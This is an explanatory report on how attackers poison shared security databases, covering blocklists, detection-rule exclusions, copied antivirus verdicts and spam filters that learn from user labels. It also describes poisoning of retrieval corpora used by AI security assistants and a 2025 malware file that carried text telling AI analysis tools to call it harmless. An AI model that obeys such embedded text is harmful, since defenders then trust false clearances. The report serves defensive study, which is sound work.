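# False contributions to shared safety databases: how attackers submit them and how the databases resist

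## Shared safety databases and what an attacker gains by contributing

A shared repository is a collection of indicators, rules or documents that many parties contribute to and that tools or people act on. Computer security depends heavily on such collections. A mail server may check one before it accepts a message, and a firewall may load a new copy of another every day. Security companies, volunteers, website owners and researchers all contribute to these collections. Registration is often free, so the attackers they are meant to stop can contribute too.

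Many of the entries are threat indicators, which are technical traces of an attack that a tool can match, such as an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet), a domain name, a web address or the fingerprint of a file. A feed is a stream of indicators that a repository sends to its users' tools. Cloudflare's *What is a threat intelligence feed?* gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob to look out for Chuck because he has taken over her email account. A feed carries many such warnings in a form that software can read. An attacker can also submit false warnings, as if Chuck told Bob to look out for Alice.

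AbuseIPDB, run by the Pennsylvania company Marathon Studios, is a blocklist of IP addresses. Website administrators report the addresses that attacks come from, and anyone can look up the reports. According to AbuseIPDB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each reported address has a rating from 0 to 100 for confidence that it is malicious, and users may block connections based on that rating.

Other repositories hold detection rules, which are standing queries that monitoring software runs against a company's logs. The main repository for rules in the Sigma format has more than 3,000. One rule raises an alert when somebody uses certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates, to re-encode a file as text, because intruders can do this to smuggle data out. SigmaHQ, the project behind the repository, lists more than two dozen products and projects that use its rules, including the monitoring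 platform Security Onion, which updates its rules automatically every day.

The newest kind of shared database is a document collection that an AI security assistant searches. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds documents and a language model answers from them. The collection searched is called the retrieval corpus. If an analyst asks which group uses a certain piece of malware, the search pulls up company reports, blog posts and feed entries, and the model writes its answer from those. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes such pipelines as the dominant way of using language models on threat information, since a model alone lacks current knowledge. It also notes that adversaries can put falsified reports into open feeds. Placing false material in data that a system learns from or looks things up in is called poisoning.

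### From report to block, and back

Suppose a website owner finds that the address 203.0.113.1 tried hundreds of passwords on her server overnight, and she reports it.

A repository sets rules for who may submit reports and how many. AbuseIPDB requires an account for automated reports, allows a free account 1,000 of them a day, and lets each account report the same address once every 15 minutes. The blocklist organisation Spamhaus also takes reports from anyone with an account (Krohlas, 2026, *How to report suspicious activity to Spamhaus (with all the right info!)*), and it limits the rate of reports.

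The database's operators then decide whether to believe the report. AbuseIPDB's *Reporting Policy* requires a detailed description of an attack no more than 60 days old. It forbids reports based on AbuseIPDB's own rating, which would make the rating reinforce itself. Spamhaus asks for a short technical reason and, ideally, screenshots. Some communities automate most of this checking. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group that published a free blocklist from March 2020. The group's software looked up each submitted domain on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from dozens of security scanners. It listed domains with ten or more detections, sent those with four to ten to a human reviewer, and dropped those with fewer than four. Sigma rules go through human review, but *Credible Threat Detection?* (Virkud,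 Wang and Bates, 2026) describes the evaluation as informal and reports some inexperienced contributions from the wider community.

How much a report counts depends on how the database combines it with others. AbuseIPDB starts from the natural logarithm of the number of distinct reporters. Ten reporters give a base value of about 2.3 and a hundred give about 4.6, so ninety more reporters only double it. Reports also lose weight as they age, and those from verified webmasters and from supporters who pay or link to AbuseIPDB count slightly more. AbuseIPDB says its formula prevents any one reporter from overpowering the ratings, but the published formula counts accounts, and one person can open ten. When one party acts through many accounts that look independent, it is called a Sybil attack. Other databases, including the blocklist network CrowdSec, weight each contributor's reports by a trust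 score based on past behaviour.

When the repository distributes an entry, it chooses who receives it and how much of the entry's history to include. Recipients often pass entries on. Galloway, Chang and colleagues warn in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* that this resharing can create an illusion of consensus, in which several lists agree because they copied the same source.

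The user of the feed, or whoever configured the user's tools, decides whether a match makes a tool log the connection, warn someone or block it. The response can be fast. When Galloway and colleagues sent harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security vendors, the first analyses almost always came within half an hour. Within a day, filters often blocked the domains that the programs contacted, and registrars suspended domains after 8 to 11 days.

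The last stage is correction, where somebody must decide who may ask for a removal, what proof to require, and who will carry the retraction to all the copies. AbuseIPDB gives reports less weight as they age and reserves the right to delete reports and suspend reporters. Spamhaus accepts requests to remove wrong listings from URLhaus, a partner's list of web addresses that spread malware, and the partner shuts out contributors who break its submission rules. Honest complaints can be numerous. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Indicator of Benignity*, counted 123,491 reports of wrongly flagged domains that the security company Palo Alto Networks received from 2019 to 2024, of which the company confirmed 121,073, about 98 per cent. When nearly all complaints are valid, staff have good reason to believe the next one, which helps an attacker who asks them to clear his own domain.

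### Four aims

A false accusation is a contribution that makes a tool treat something harmless as harmful. In October 2024 somebody tried this on Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, that hides who is communicating with whom. An internet connection normally opens with a short message called a SYN packet, which carries a return address that the sender can fake on many networks. The attacker sent SYN packets carrying the addresses of Tor relays, apparently to get the relays onto blocklists. Osservatorio Nessuno's *censorship attack against the tor network* (2024) reports that the attacker aimed the packets at decoy machines and at networks whose intrusion detectors send complaints, sometimes automatically. The complaints reached the companies that host the relays. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's blog, reports that a few relays went offline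 temporarily, that some hosts suspended accounts, and that investigators had the source of the packets shut down on November 7.

In this case, honest third parties filed the false reports, so the attacker didn't have to. Checking the reporters' identities or records would have found nothing wrong, but checking the evidence works better. AbuseIPDB accepts a report of an ordinary (TCP) connection only if the two machines completed the opening exchange of messages. An attacker who forges the source address normally cannot complete that exchange, because the reply goes to the address's real owner.

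An attacker can also get a harmless website flagged by naming it in malware. RaazNet's *Attack Without a Hack* recounts how somebody wrote a malicious program that named mahsaalert.com, a harmless website, as its control server. Within 48 hours, threat feeds had labelled the site as attack infrastructure. RaazNet guesses that the attacker spent about eight hours on this and estimates that getting the site off every list would take three to six months. Both figures come from one small outlet, but such an imbalance is plausible wherever listing is automatic and each list handles removals separately.

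A false clearance is a contribution that makes a tool treat something harmful as harmless. In a rule repository it would probably be an exclusion, a line that stops a rule from raising alerts in a stated circumstance. Maintainers routinely add exclusions for good reasons. In November 2021, for example, a maintainer added a line to a Sigma rule that detects programs reading the memory where Windows keeps login credentials, so that the rule no longer raised an alert when the program was taskhostw.exe, a part of Windows. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of such edits. It counts 1,642 occasions on which maintainers added exclusions and 304 on which they removed them, and estimates that 86.7 per cent of exclusions remain in force after three years. By choosing the right filename, an intruder without special privileges can satisfy 64.1 per cent of the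 exclusions that name a file path.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied routine tuning and do not report any sabotage. But a planted exclusion would look much like the legitimate ones, and nothing in their figures suggests that anyone would later remove it. An attacker may not need to plant one, because the public rules show which filenames they exclude.

An attacker can also use written text to get a real threat cleared. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) describes an attacker who publishes a claim that a real software flaw does not exist, hoping that systems which gather security news will accept it. Someone made a more direct attempt in June 2025 by anonymously uploading a malicious file to VirusTotal. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found that the file contained text addressed to AI analysis tools and meant to make them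 class the file as harmless. The attempt failed, according to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way to tell AI-based detection*.

Some attackers flood reviewers with submissions only to use up their time, and the clearest case comes from journalism. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* documents a pro-Russian campaign that sent fabricated videos, screenshots and pictures of graffiti to more than 800 organisations, many of them news outlets, and asked them to verify the material. The senders wanted to divert fact-checkers' effort, or to have them spread the stories by debunking them. CheckFirst later counted over 700 targeted emails and nearly 600 false items since September 2024. The tactic becomes less effective, at least against people who have learned to recognise it. SEECheck's *Operation Overload in SEE* finds that the campaign continues but now has much less effect on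 fact-checkers in Southeast Europe.

Security teams have less spare capacity. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (2025) lists flooding among the attacks that threaten systems for extracting threat information from text. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite figures from one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent, or about two to thirteen a day, were true attacks.

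The remaining aim is to discredit the repository so that its users drop it or stop acting on what it sends. The Tor incident had a similar effect on a security firm that was behind much of the reporting on the forged scans. The Tor Project afterwards endorsed calls to treat that firm's reports with caution. There is no sign that the attacker was targeting the firm, but an attacker could use the same method to discredit a source deliberately. People who stopped trusting that source would then miss its true reports too.

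### Why an attack is harder to handle than an error

Shared safety databases already receive many honest mistakes, and they usually guard against them by waiting for several people to agree. If three reporters each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a given address, and their mistakes are independent, all three will do so about once in a million times. An attacker with three accounts can produce the same false agreement whenever he likes, because the accounts only appear to be independent.

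An attacker also chooses the target. Bouwman and colleagues inspected 250 domains from the coalition's blocklist by hand and judged three to be legitimate, an error rate of about 1 per cent. That rate is good for accidental errors, which can affect more or less any domain. But an attacker who wants one particular hospital's domain blocked needs only a single false entry, which would hardly change the overall rate.

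An attacker can also choose when to contribute. Jia and colleagues note that a retrieval corpus may hold very little about a newly emerging threat, which makes it easier for a false document to be retrieved for the model.

Unlike honest mistakes, attacks change in response to the checks. Galloway and colleagues took three internet addresses that security vendors use when testing suspicious files, and found 874 files containing them in 90 days of VirusTotal uploads. They think these files were written to recognise the vendors' test machines and avoid analysis there. One published report describes malware that connects to a public website to download its list of addresses to avoid, so its operators can update the list when vendors change addresses.

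An attacker can also submit accurate reports for months first, to build a good record wherever that earns extra weight. This can take little effort, since true reports about other people's attacks are easy to find and copy. The coalition lowered its VirusTotal threshold for sources that its administrators considered reliable. That was a sensible response to good reports getting stuck, but a false report from one of those sources would also have faced a weaker check.

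### Why the repositories stay open

A repository could avoid much of this by accepting reports only from a few known companies, but it would then miss some threats. Bouwman and colleagues cite many studies in which threat feeds, including expensive commercial ones, barely overlap, so no small group of suppliers sees most threats. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* notes that news of software flaws tends to appear on informal channels before it reaches official databases. Outsiders were still proposing rules for new malware and reporting false alarms in November 2026 on the forum of Emerging Threats, which publishes rules for spotting malicious network traffic.

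The coalition's own record gives more qualified support. By the time it listed domains on its blocklist, existing defences had already acted against 58.4 per cent of them, but against only 25.1 per cent of those related to COVID-19, the coalition's subject. Pooling information therefore added something, but it is less clear how much of that came from open membership, because companies supplied most of the list. Of more than 4,000 members, 47 contributed indicators through the group's main sharing channel, and ten of those made 90 per cent of the contributions. Only 1.23 per cent of the listed domains came from that channel.

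The checking was part of the reason. Listing a domain that ten scanners already recognise adds little new information, and only 5.14 per cent of the domains that members submitted through the channel reached the blocklist. The strict threshold kept false accusations low but also excluded much of what a volunteer might have seen first. In June 2020 the administrators tried to loosen it with a bot that let any member judge a submitted domain. Bouwman and colleagues observe that this opened the vetting to people with unverified expertise and possibly hostile motives. Most of the volunteers had drifted away by then, and the bot came too late to make a difference.

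## How false threat indicators spread between security companies

The COVID-19 coalition listed a domain automatically once ten scanners on VirusTotal had flagged it. Ten flags often represent fewer than ten independent opinions, because security companies license detection software from one another, exchange samples and look at each other's verdicts. One company's mistake can therefore spread to several others within days, and an attacker who can cause the first mistake may not need to cause the rest.

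Files usually reach security companies through a shared scanner. Someone uploads a file to VirusTotal, which runs it through more than 70 antivirus engines, the parts of antivirus products that decide whether a file is malicious. If an engine seems to have missed something, VirusTotal sends the sample to the company behind that engine, according to WeLiveSecurity's *kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post by researchers at the antivirus company ESET. Companies can also subscribe to a stream of newly uploaded files. Domains and web addresses are often shared without the file they came from. For example, one company runs a suspicious program, notes which domain it contacts, and shares only the domain.

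A security company can judge a file by running it on a test machine and watching what it does, or it can flag the file because several rivals already do. In 2010 antivirus laboratories received tens of thousands of samples a day, too many for their staff to examine by hand. Product tests added a commercial reason to copy. *On the way to better testing*, an article on Securelist, the blog of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, describes magazines that ordered cheap tests with hundreds of thousands of files. The testers could check only some of the files themselves, so they classified the rest by source and by whether other scanners flagged them. As a result, a product lost marks for correctly treating a file as harmless if its rivals had flagged it.

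Other verdicts agree because they come from the same software. *MalDICT* (2023), a set of labelled malware collections, identifies 11 antivirus products that used BitDefender's engine to varying degrees. Some products also share an owner. Scan results still list these products under separate names, so a user who counts names may count one judgement several times.

### Planted detections and doctored files

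In 2009, a German computer magazine tested whether security companies copy each other's detections. It created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

Kaspersky repeated the test, with more files, for journalists who visited Moscow in January 2010. Its staff created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them, and over the next few days uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal again. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files.

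It is less clear how many of those companies had copied the fake detections. Kaspersky conceded that aggressive heuristics, general rules that flag a file for resembling malware, had probably caused some of the detections. ESET's researchers, whose own product flagged none of the files, pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two, and at least one had called them suspicious rather than malicious. The ten files without fake detections could have helped settle this, because heuristics should have flagged them about as often as the other ten. Securelist doesn't report how often they were flagged, though it concludes that other scanners' verdicts had obviously influenced some of the results.

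The false detections may also have spread beyond the ten useless files that Kaspersky planted. At least two products reportedly flagged a trivial "hello world" program built with the same compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program) and the same settings. ESET's researchers wondered whether those companies had derived a general rule from Kaspersky's fake detections. If so, their products could wrongly flag any program built the same way.

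The two companies soon made peace. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint note on Securelist, Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and David Harley of ESET agreed that false detections can and do pass from one company to another. They did not blame VirusTotal, whose operators had never endorsed using it to validate samples.

Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, ran a similar test but never flagged the files itself, its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015). The company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them at once, and a week later half of the products did. Sharov concluded that many products follow the leaders. The increase over the week fits that explanation, but the first seven products presumably had no earlier detections to follow, so some of the result probably comes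 from engines that treat any modified program as suspicious.

Kaspersky's test worked because other companies respected its verdicts. An ordinary attacker could not count on that, but another method required only an anonymous upload. The attacker took a legitimate file that many computers need, inserted malicious code into it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Antivirus engines correctly flagged the modified file. Some then flagged the original too, because engines can recognise a file without an exact match and the two files shared most of their code.

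Microsoft ran into this in March 2013, when customers called to complain that its antivirus program had quarantined harmless printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who directed the company's antimalware research, needed about six hours to work out why. Over the following months, his team found hundreds and then thousands of good files that somebody had altered to look bad. The antivirus company Avast found doctored network drivers, with duplicates for different language versions. AVG, another antivirus company, received such files in waves about four times a year for roughly four years. The last wave came early in 2013. AVG's former technology chief said the problem stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its engine.

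These uploads did contain malicious code, so checking each one more carefully would not have been enough. A company also has to test each new detection on known good files before sending it to customers. Sharov described such tests as part of what a good antivirus company does behind the scenes.

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees, speaking anonymously, had accused the company of inducing false detections at Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals, off and on for more than ten years and most heavily from 2009 to 2013. They said that researchers had spent weeks or months at a time working out how to fool rival engines, and that the co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against companies he thought were copying his software.

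Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied all of this. It said that it had run only one experiment, in 2010, had made it public, and had used files so useless that flagging them would harm nobody. It also said that in November 2012 the planted files had led Kaspersky itself to misclassify files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

Nobody has established who planted the files. Leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare what they knew. Motherboard (2015) reports that, according to Eugene Kaspersky, a closed-door investigation brought no breakthrough. Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit, because he cared more about fixing the weakness. Avast's chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who wanted to amuse themselves by tricking the industry. It is also unknown whether one party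 was behind all the waves, and how many customers they affected.

The case against Kaspersky rests on the two anonymous accounts. Neither source would describe a specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. The 2010 experiment shows that Kaspersky resented the copying and knew how to expose it, which is some evidence of a motive, but anybody who could upload a file to VirusTotal could have tried the attack with doctored files. By 2015, security executives considered false detections much less of a problem, partly because companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict.

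### Tracing harmless programs through 30 companies

In a more recent and much more detailed study of how accusations spread, Galloway and colleagues sent 30 security vendors harmless programs that imitated a keylogger, a program that records what somebody types, so that the vendors would judge them malicious. The programs did not store or transmit what they recorded, and they displayed a notice for any human analyst watching.

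Each program also reported where it was running. When a vendor ran it on a test machine, it contacted a domain that the researchers owned, using a long name that encoded the original submission, a random label for that run and a scrambled description of the machine. It then left behind a modified copy of itself that carried these details. If another company obtained and ran the copy, the name that the copy contacted recorded both runs. The researchers stopped the chain after five generations so that the copies would not multiply indefinitely. They used the names that reached their server to work out which company had passed a program to which. They identified many of the companies from published analysis reports or by hand and grouped the remaining machines by similarity, so the number of outside recipients is approximate.

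Vendors eventually analysed 20 of the 30 programs in the first experiment. Only about one submission in six led a vendor to share a program with others. Most antivirus companies received more than they passed on, and four central companies did much of the sharing. Three of these took in programs from others and sent new ones out, while the fourth ran a public feed with crowdsourced contributions. A program submitted to the fourth reached 37 other groups of machines, many of them probably separate companies. An attacker who wants a false accusation to spread would therefore send it to one of these four companies.

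Some programs came back to where they had started. In one pattern, a platform ran a program, an outside company obtained the copy and ran it, and the next copy returned to the platform. Galloway and colleagues see a benefit in this, since several companies together may uncover behaviour that one would miss. But they also found that the link between a program and its copies is often lost, so a company could mistake its own item for a report from another company.

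Domains spread further than the programs that contacted them. In extreme cases, the researchers recorded more than 100 lookups of a domain per day during the first week, over 20 times the number of program runs in that period. Many companies that looked up a domain had probably never received the program that contacted it. They could see that somebody had called the domain malicious but could not examine the evidence.

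The researchers used nine domains across three experiments, and all nine were blocked, listed or suspended within the 90 days they watched. Filters that refuse to look up bad domains took between one hour and two days to block four. Two appeared on public lists within about an hour. The registrar, the company that registered the domains for the researchers, acted more slowly and suspended six.

The registrar suspended three domains whose web addresses had only one detection each on VirusTotal. On average, 27.5 engines flagged a program, but only about three flagged the web address it contacted. Galloway and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the number of detections and whether a domain was later blocked or suspended, though nine domains are too few to rule one out. In one case they traced from start to finish, a copy of the program entered a public malware collection and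 its domain appeared on a blocklist. The registrar then cited that one blocklist as its reason for suspending the domain.

The third experiment bears most directly on false accusation. The researchers packed WinRAR, a popular file-compression program, which means they compressed and encrypted it inside a wrapper that unpacks it when it runs. Malware authors pack programs to hide their contents, but makers of legitimate software also do it to protect their code. Between 31 and 40 of 72 engines flagged the packed copy, depending on where the researchers submitted it. Between 31 and 35 had flagged the unpacked imitation keylogger, which suggests that many engines were reacting to WinRAR's wrapper. In the second experiment, which used a packed version of the keylogger, 85 per cent of the antivirus vendors and 57 per cent of the vendors that specialise in running suspicious files never ran the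 program inside.

The registrar suspended all three domains used in the WinRAR experiment, after 8, 9 and 11 days. Neither the file nor the domains contained anything harmful, though the file behaved a little oddly by contacting an unfamiliar domain under a long, random-looking name.

Galloway and colleagues did not set out to test whether an attacker could do the same to somebody else's domain. They registered all nine domains themselves and picked names that nobody had registered before, so the companies had no good history to weigh against the accusation. A hospital's or a newspaper's domain would have years of ordinary traffic. The listing of mahsaalert.com suggests that such attacks can succeed against a real website, but one case is not enough to estimate how often. The researchers also did not measure how many of the verdicts were copies, or how hard it would be to get a block lifted.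 They used only free services, and paid ones usually keep submissions private, which may slow the spread.

### What a copied report is worth

A small calculation shows how much copying matters. Suppose that 1 per cent of the domains that somebody checks are malicious, so the odds that a given domain is malicious are 1 to 99. Suppose also that a company is ten times as likely to report a malicious domain as a harmless one. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by ten. After two independent reports the odds are

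1/99 × 10 × 10 = 100/99,

which is a probability of about 50 per cent. If the second report is merely a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the odds are

1/99 × 10 = 10/99,

or about 9 per cent. Anyone who mistakes the copy for a second opinion will believe the accusation more than five times as strongly as the evidence warrants. Further copies make the mistake worse. Fifteen independent reports of this quality would leave practically no doubt, but fifteen reports with one origin, such as Kaspersky's and those of 14 imitators, would still leave the probability at 9 per cent.

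Even occasional copying makes the second company's report much weaker evidence. Suppose the second company copies the first company's verdict one time in ten and otherwise judges for itself, flagging half of all malicious domains and 5 per cent of harmless ones, again a ratio of ten. Once the first company has flagged a domain, the second will flag it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if the domain is malicious, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 if it is harmless. The second report now multiplies the odds by only 3.8, and the probability that the domain is malicious after both reports is about 28 per cent instead of 50. If the company copies half the time, the multiplier falls to 1.4 and the probability to 13 per cent. Independent mistakes seldom coincide, so even a little copying accounts for most of the cases in which both companies wrongly flag the same domain.

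Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 academic papers that relied on VirusTotal and found that 50 of them treated a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it. Others required more engines to agree, which helps only to the extent that the engines reach their verdicts independently. The researchers also had 65 engines scan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. Some groups of engines gave such similar answers that Zhu and colleagues advise against treating them as independent.

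Researchers disagree about how much of that similarity comes from copying. Zhu and colleagues looked for engines that changed a verdict to match another company's, and judged label copying to be widespread. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022) examined 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016. It calculated how often each pair of 93 engines agreed about files that both had scanned, then tested how much of this agreement simple direct links, such as copying, licensing or a common owner, could explain. These links explained less of the agreement than people had thought, and the relationships between engines changed considerably over time.

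This is only mildly reassuring for somebody deciding whether to block a file, because engines that never use each other's verdicts can still make the same mistake if they work in similar ways. If many engines treat packed files as suspicious, that could have produced most of the detections of WinRAR without any copying. The odds would then be much the same as with copying, because the second report would again add little evidence to the first.

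One remedy is to count related products as one. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus labels to work out which family a piece of malware belongs to, treats matching labels from products with known links as a single vote. This removes the most obvious double counting, but it depends on a list of known links, which Joyce and colleagues' results suggest would go out of date. They propose giving each engine a weight that changes over time.

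Another approach is to look for copying in the timing of verdicts. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022), which examined scanners of web addresses, notes that a copying scanner's verdicts should change in the same way as the original's after a delay. A scanner that works independently but more slowly could produce the same pattern, so timing can suggest copying more easily than it can prove it.

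### How little the feeds overlap

Because independent reports are worth much more than copies, a cautious user might act only on indicators that appear in two unrelated feeds, but few indicators do.

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight feeds of file fingerprints, mostly with data from December 2017 to July 2018. Of the addresses listed for scanning the internet, 73 per cent appeared in only one feed of that kind. The figure was 88 per cent for addresses listed for password guessing and over 97 per cent for the remaining categories, including spam and malware. Requiring an entry to appear in two feeds would therefore have discarded most of the information, while accepting entries from a single feed would have let through a false entry in any one of them.

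When two feeds overlapped, Li and colleagues could not tell whether one had copied the other. One small feed shared 93 per cent of its entries with a much larger one, and the larger feed had listed 88 per cent of the shared entries first. The small feed may have copied the larger one, or the larger feed may have detected the same attackers sooner.

The feeds also contained errors. Of the 47 address feeds, 33 listed at least one address that no network had been using in the week before. Such an address cannot have completed a connection, so its presence in a list of password guessers, for example, points to forged traffic or poor checking. (One spam feed, where such addresses made up 79 per cent of the entries, probably included them on purpose.) Twenty-one feeds listed addresses belonging to very popular domains, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. Some feeds listed addresses of content delivery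 networks, which serve many unrelated websites from the same machines, so blocking one bad site would also block harmless ones. There is no sign that an attacker caused any of this, but if GitHub's address can be listed by accident, an attacker could presumably get a little-known website's address listed too.

Absence from the feeds also meant little. The researchers compared the feeds that listed scanning addresses with data from a network telescope, a block of over 16 million largely unused addresses that records whatever traffic arrives. The telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months, and all the feeds together contained less than 2 per cent of them.

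These figures are now old, but newer, narrower measurements are consistent with them. *BotScan* (2026), a system for finding the machines behind networks of hijacked household devices, identified 382 live malicious addresses and looked them up in three services. On VirusTotal, 300 were flagged by at least one scanner. URLhaus listed 267. IBM's X-Force had flagged only 80, and the researchers interpreted its risk scores for the other 302 as harmless ratings. *TIBlender* (2026), which collects indicators from social media, compared its results with six public feeds and found that each feed lacked between 83 and 99.6 per cent of its indicators. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites an earlier study by Bouwman and colleagues in which feeds from two leading commercial vendors overlapped by only 2.5 to 4 per cent, even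 for attackers that both were tracking.

Low overlap has an innocent explanation, since different companies watch different parts of the internet. But it makes a doubtful entry hard to check when only one list contains it. Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025), in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, compared three free lists of dangerous domains from June 2025. Two of the lists had 55,451 domains in common, but only 665 appeared in all three. Sometimes one list's curator blocked a frequently visited domain that another's deliberately allowed. The lists largely lacked provenance, which is the record of where an entry came from and who handled it. Without it, someone who finds a domain on two lists can't easily tell whether two people saw an attack or one list copied the other.

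## False reports and tampered rules in filters that learn from users

Besides using blocklists, many spam filters learn from messages that users have labelled as spam or legitimate, and judge a new message by how much it resembles the old ones. A false report to such a filter can affect every later message that resembles the reported one, whereas a false entry in a blocklist affects only the address or file it names.

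Consider a small filter that has learned from 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones. The word "meeting" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones, and "tender" in one and four. Each word is therefore a quarter as common in spam as in legitimate mail. For a new message, the filter multiplies these ratios. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common overall, the odds that a message with both words is spam are

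5/20 × 1/4 = 1/16,

which is a probability of about 6 per cent. The filter blocks anything above 50 per cent, so it delivers the message.

Now suppose an attacker wants the filter to block messages about a tender. He sends ten spam messages containing both words, and the recipients correctly report them as spam. "Meeting" now appears in 15 of 110 spam messages and "tender" in 11 of 110. The odds become

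(15/110)/(20/100) × (11/110)/(4/100) = 0.68 × 2.5 = 1.7,

a probability of 63 per cent, and the filter blocks the message. The rare word did most of the work, because ten extra messages change a count of one much more than a count of five.

The attacker needed no false labels for this false accusation, but he does need them to get spam delivered. Suppose "prize" appears in 40 of the original 100 spam messages and one of the 100 legitimate ones, making it 40 times as common in spam. If he sends 40 more messages containing "prize" to accounts he controls and marks them all as legitimate, the word will appear in 41 of 140 legitimate messages. It will then be only 1.4 times as common in spam, which is weak evidence for blocking a message.

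### SpamBayes and Gmail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tried to make SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, block legitimate mail. SpamBayes scores words much as the small filter does, but it uses a more elaborate statistical test to combine the scores and sorts mail as legitimate, unsure or spam. The researchers assumed that an attacker could send messages but that the filter would always treat them as spam when learning from them.

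Researchers trained the spam filter SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added about 100 attack messages. Each attack message contained 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. SpamBayes came to associate most everyday vocabulary with spam and misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. Somebody who lost that much mail would probably switch the filter off, and the spammer's advertisements would then get through.

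The attacker controlled only 1 per cent of the messages but a much larger share of the words. At 2 per cent, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail together, so anyone who looked at message sizes would have noticed them.

The targeted variant is harder to spot. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who sends a customer spam containing rivals' names and products to keep their bids from reaching the customer. They tested the attack on 20 legitimate messages, with 300 attack messages added to a mailbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30 per cent of a message's words changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the targets.

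The researchers also tested two defences. One checks how each new message would affect the filter before the filter learns from it, by training small filters with and without the message and comparing their mistakes on 50 other messages. This caught every dictionary-style attack message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. However, it requires repeated training for each message, and it failed against the targeted attack because the damage appears only when the target message arrives.

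The other defence resets the boundaries between the three groups. If an attack raises every message's score, spam may still score higher than legitimate mail, so new boundaries could separate them again. With the new boundaries, no legitimate message ended up in the spam group. But almost all the spam went into the unsure group, even when the attacker controlled only 1 per cent of the mail, so users would have had to sort it by hand.

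Spammers have since tried false labels on Gmail's filter, which is far larger. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning*, a post about his anti-abuse work at Google, that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how many messages were involved or whether any attempt let more spam through. Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so an attacker who misled one part would still have had to get past the others.

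Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or IP addresses. He also recommends running a new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. Testing on this set should reveal broad damage, but it would probably miss an attack on one company's bids, for the same reason that Nelson and colleagues' first defence did. Limits on each user also give attackers a reason to get more accounts, and Bursztein describes busy black markets that sell them.

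He also warns of false accusations. One black-market post discussed how to use Google to eliminate a competitor. He advises never letting user reports lead to a penalty without other evidence.

A filter can also examine all of one user's labels together, much as the email security company Cloudmark scores people who report spam. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this at Meta on a classifier that learned to recognise unsafe chat messages. They gave it 200 labelled messages, about ten from each simulated user. When everyone labelled honestly, the classifier misclassified 4 per cent of test messages. When half the users were trolls who reversed 80 per cent of their labels, the error rate rose to 31 per cent.

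The researchers then trained models on part of the data and compared the models' predictions with the labels on the rest. Discarding individual labels that disagreed with the predictions reduced the error to 19 per cent. Discarding all labels from users who disagreed too often, and then the remaining doubtful labels, reduced it to 12 per cent. Removing exactly the trolls' data would still have left an error of 8 per cent, because the classifier would have had fewer examples to learn from. When there were no trolls, the filtering raised the error from 4 to 5 per cent because it discarded some honest labels.

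None of the methods worked against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, users who submit only subtle unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21 per cent against them, and the method that had done best against ordinary trolls raised it to 28 per cent. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the models had little basis for identifying the false labels. Spammers who report their own new kind of spam as legitimate do much the same thing.

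### Rules that a program writes from samples

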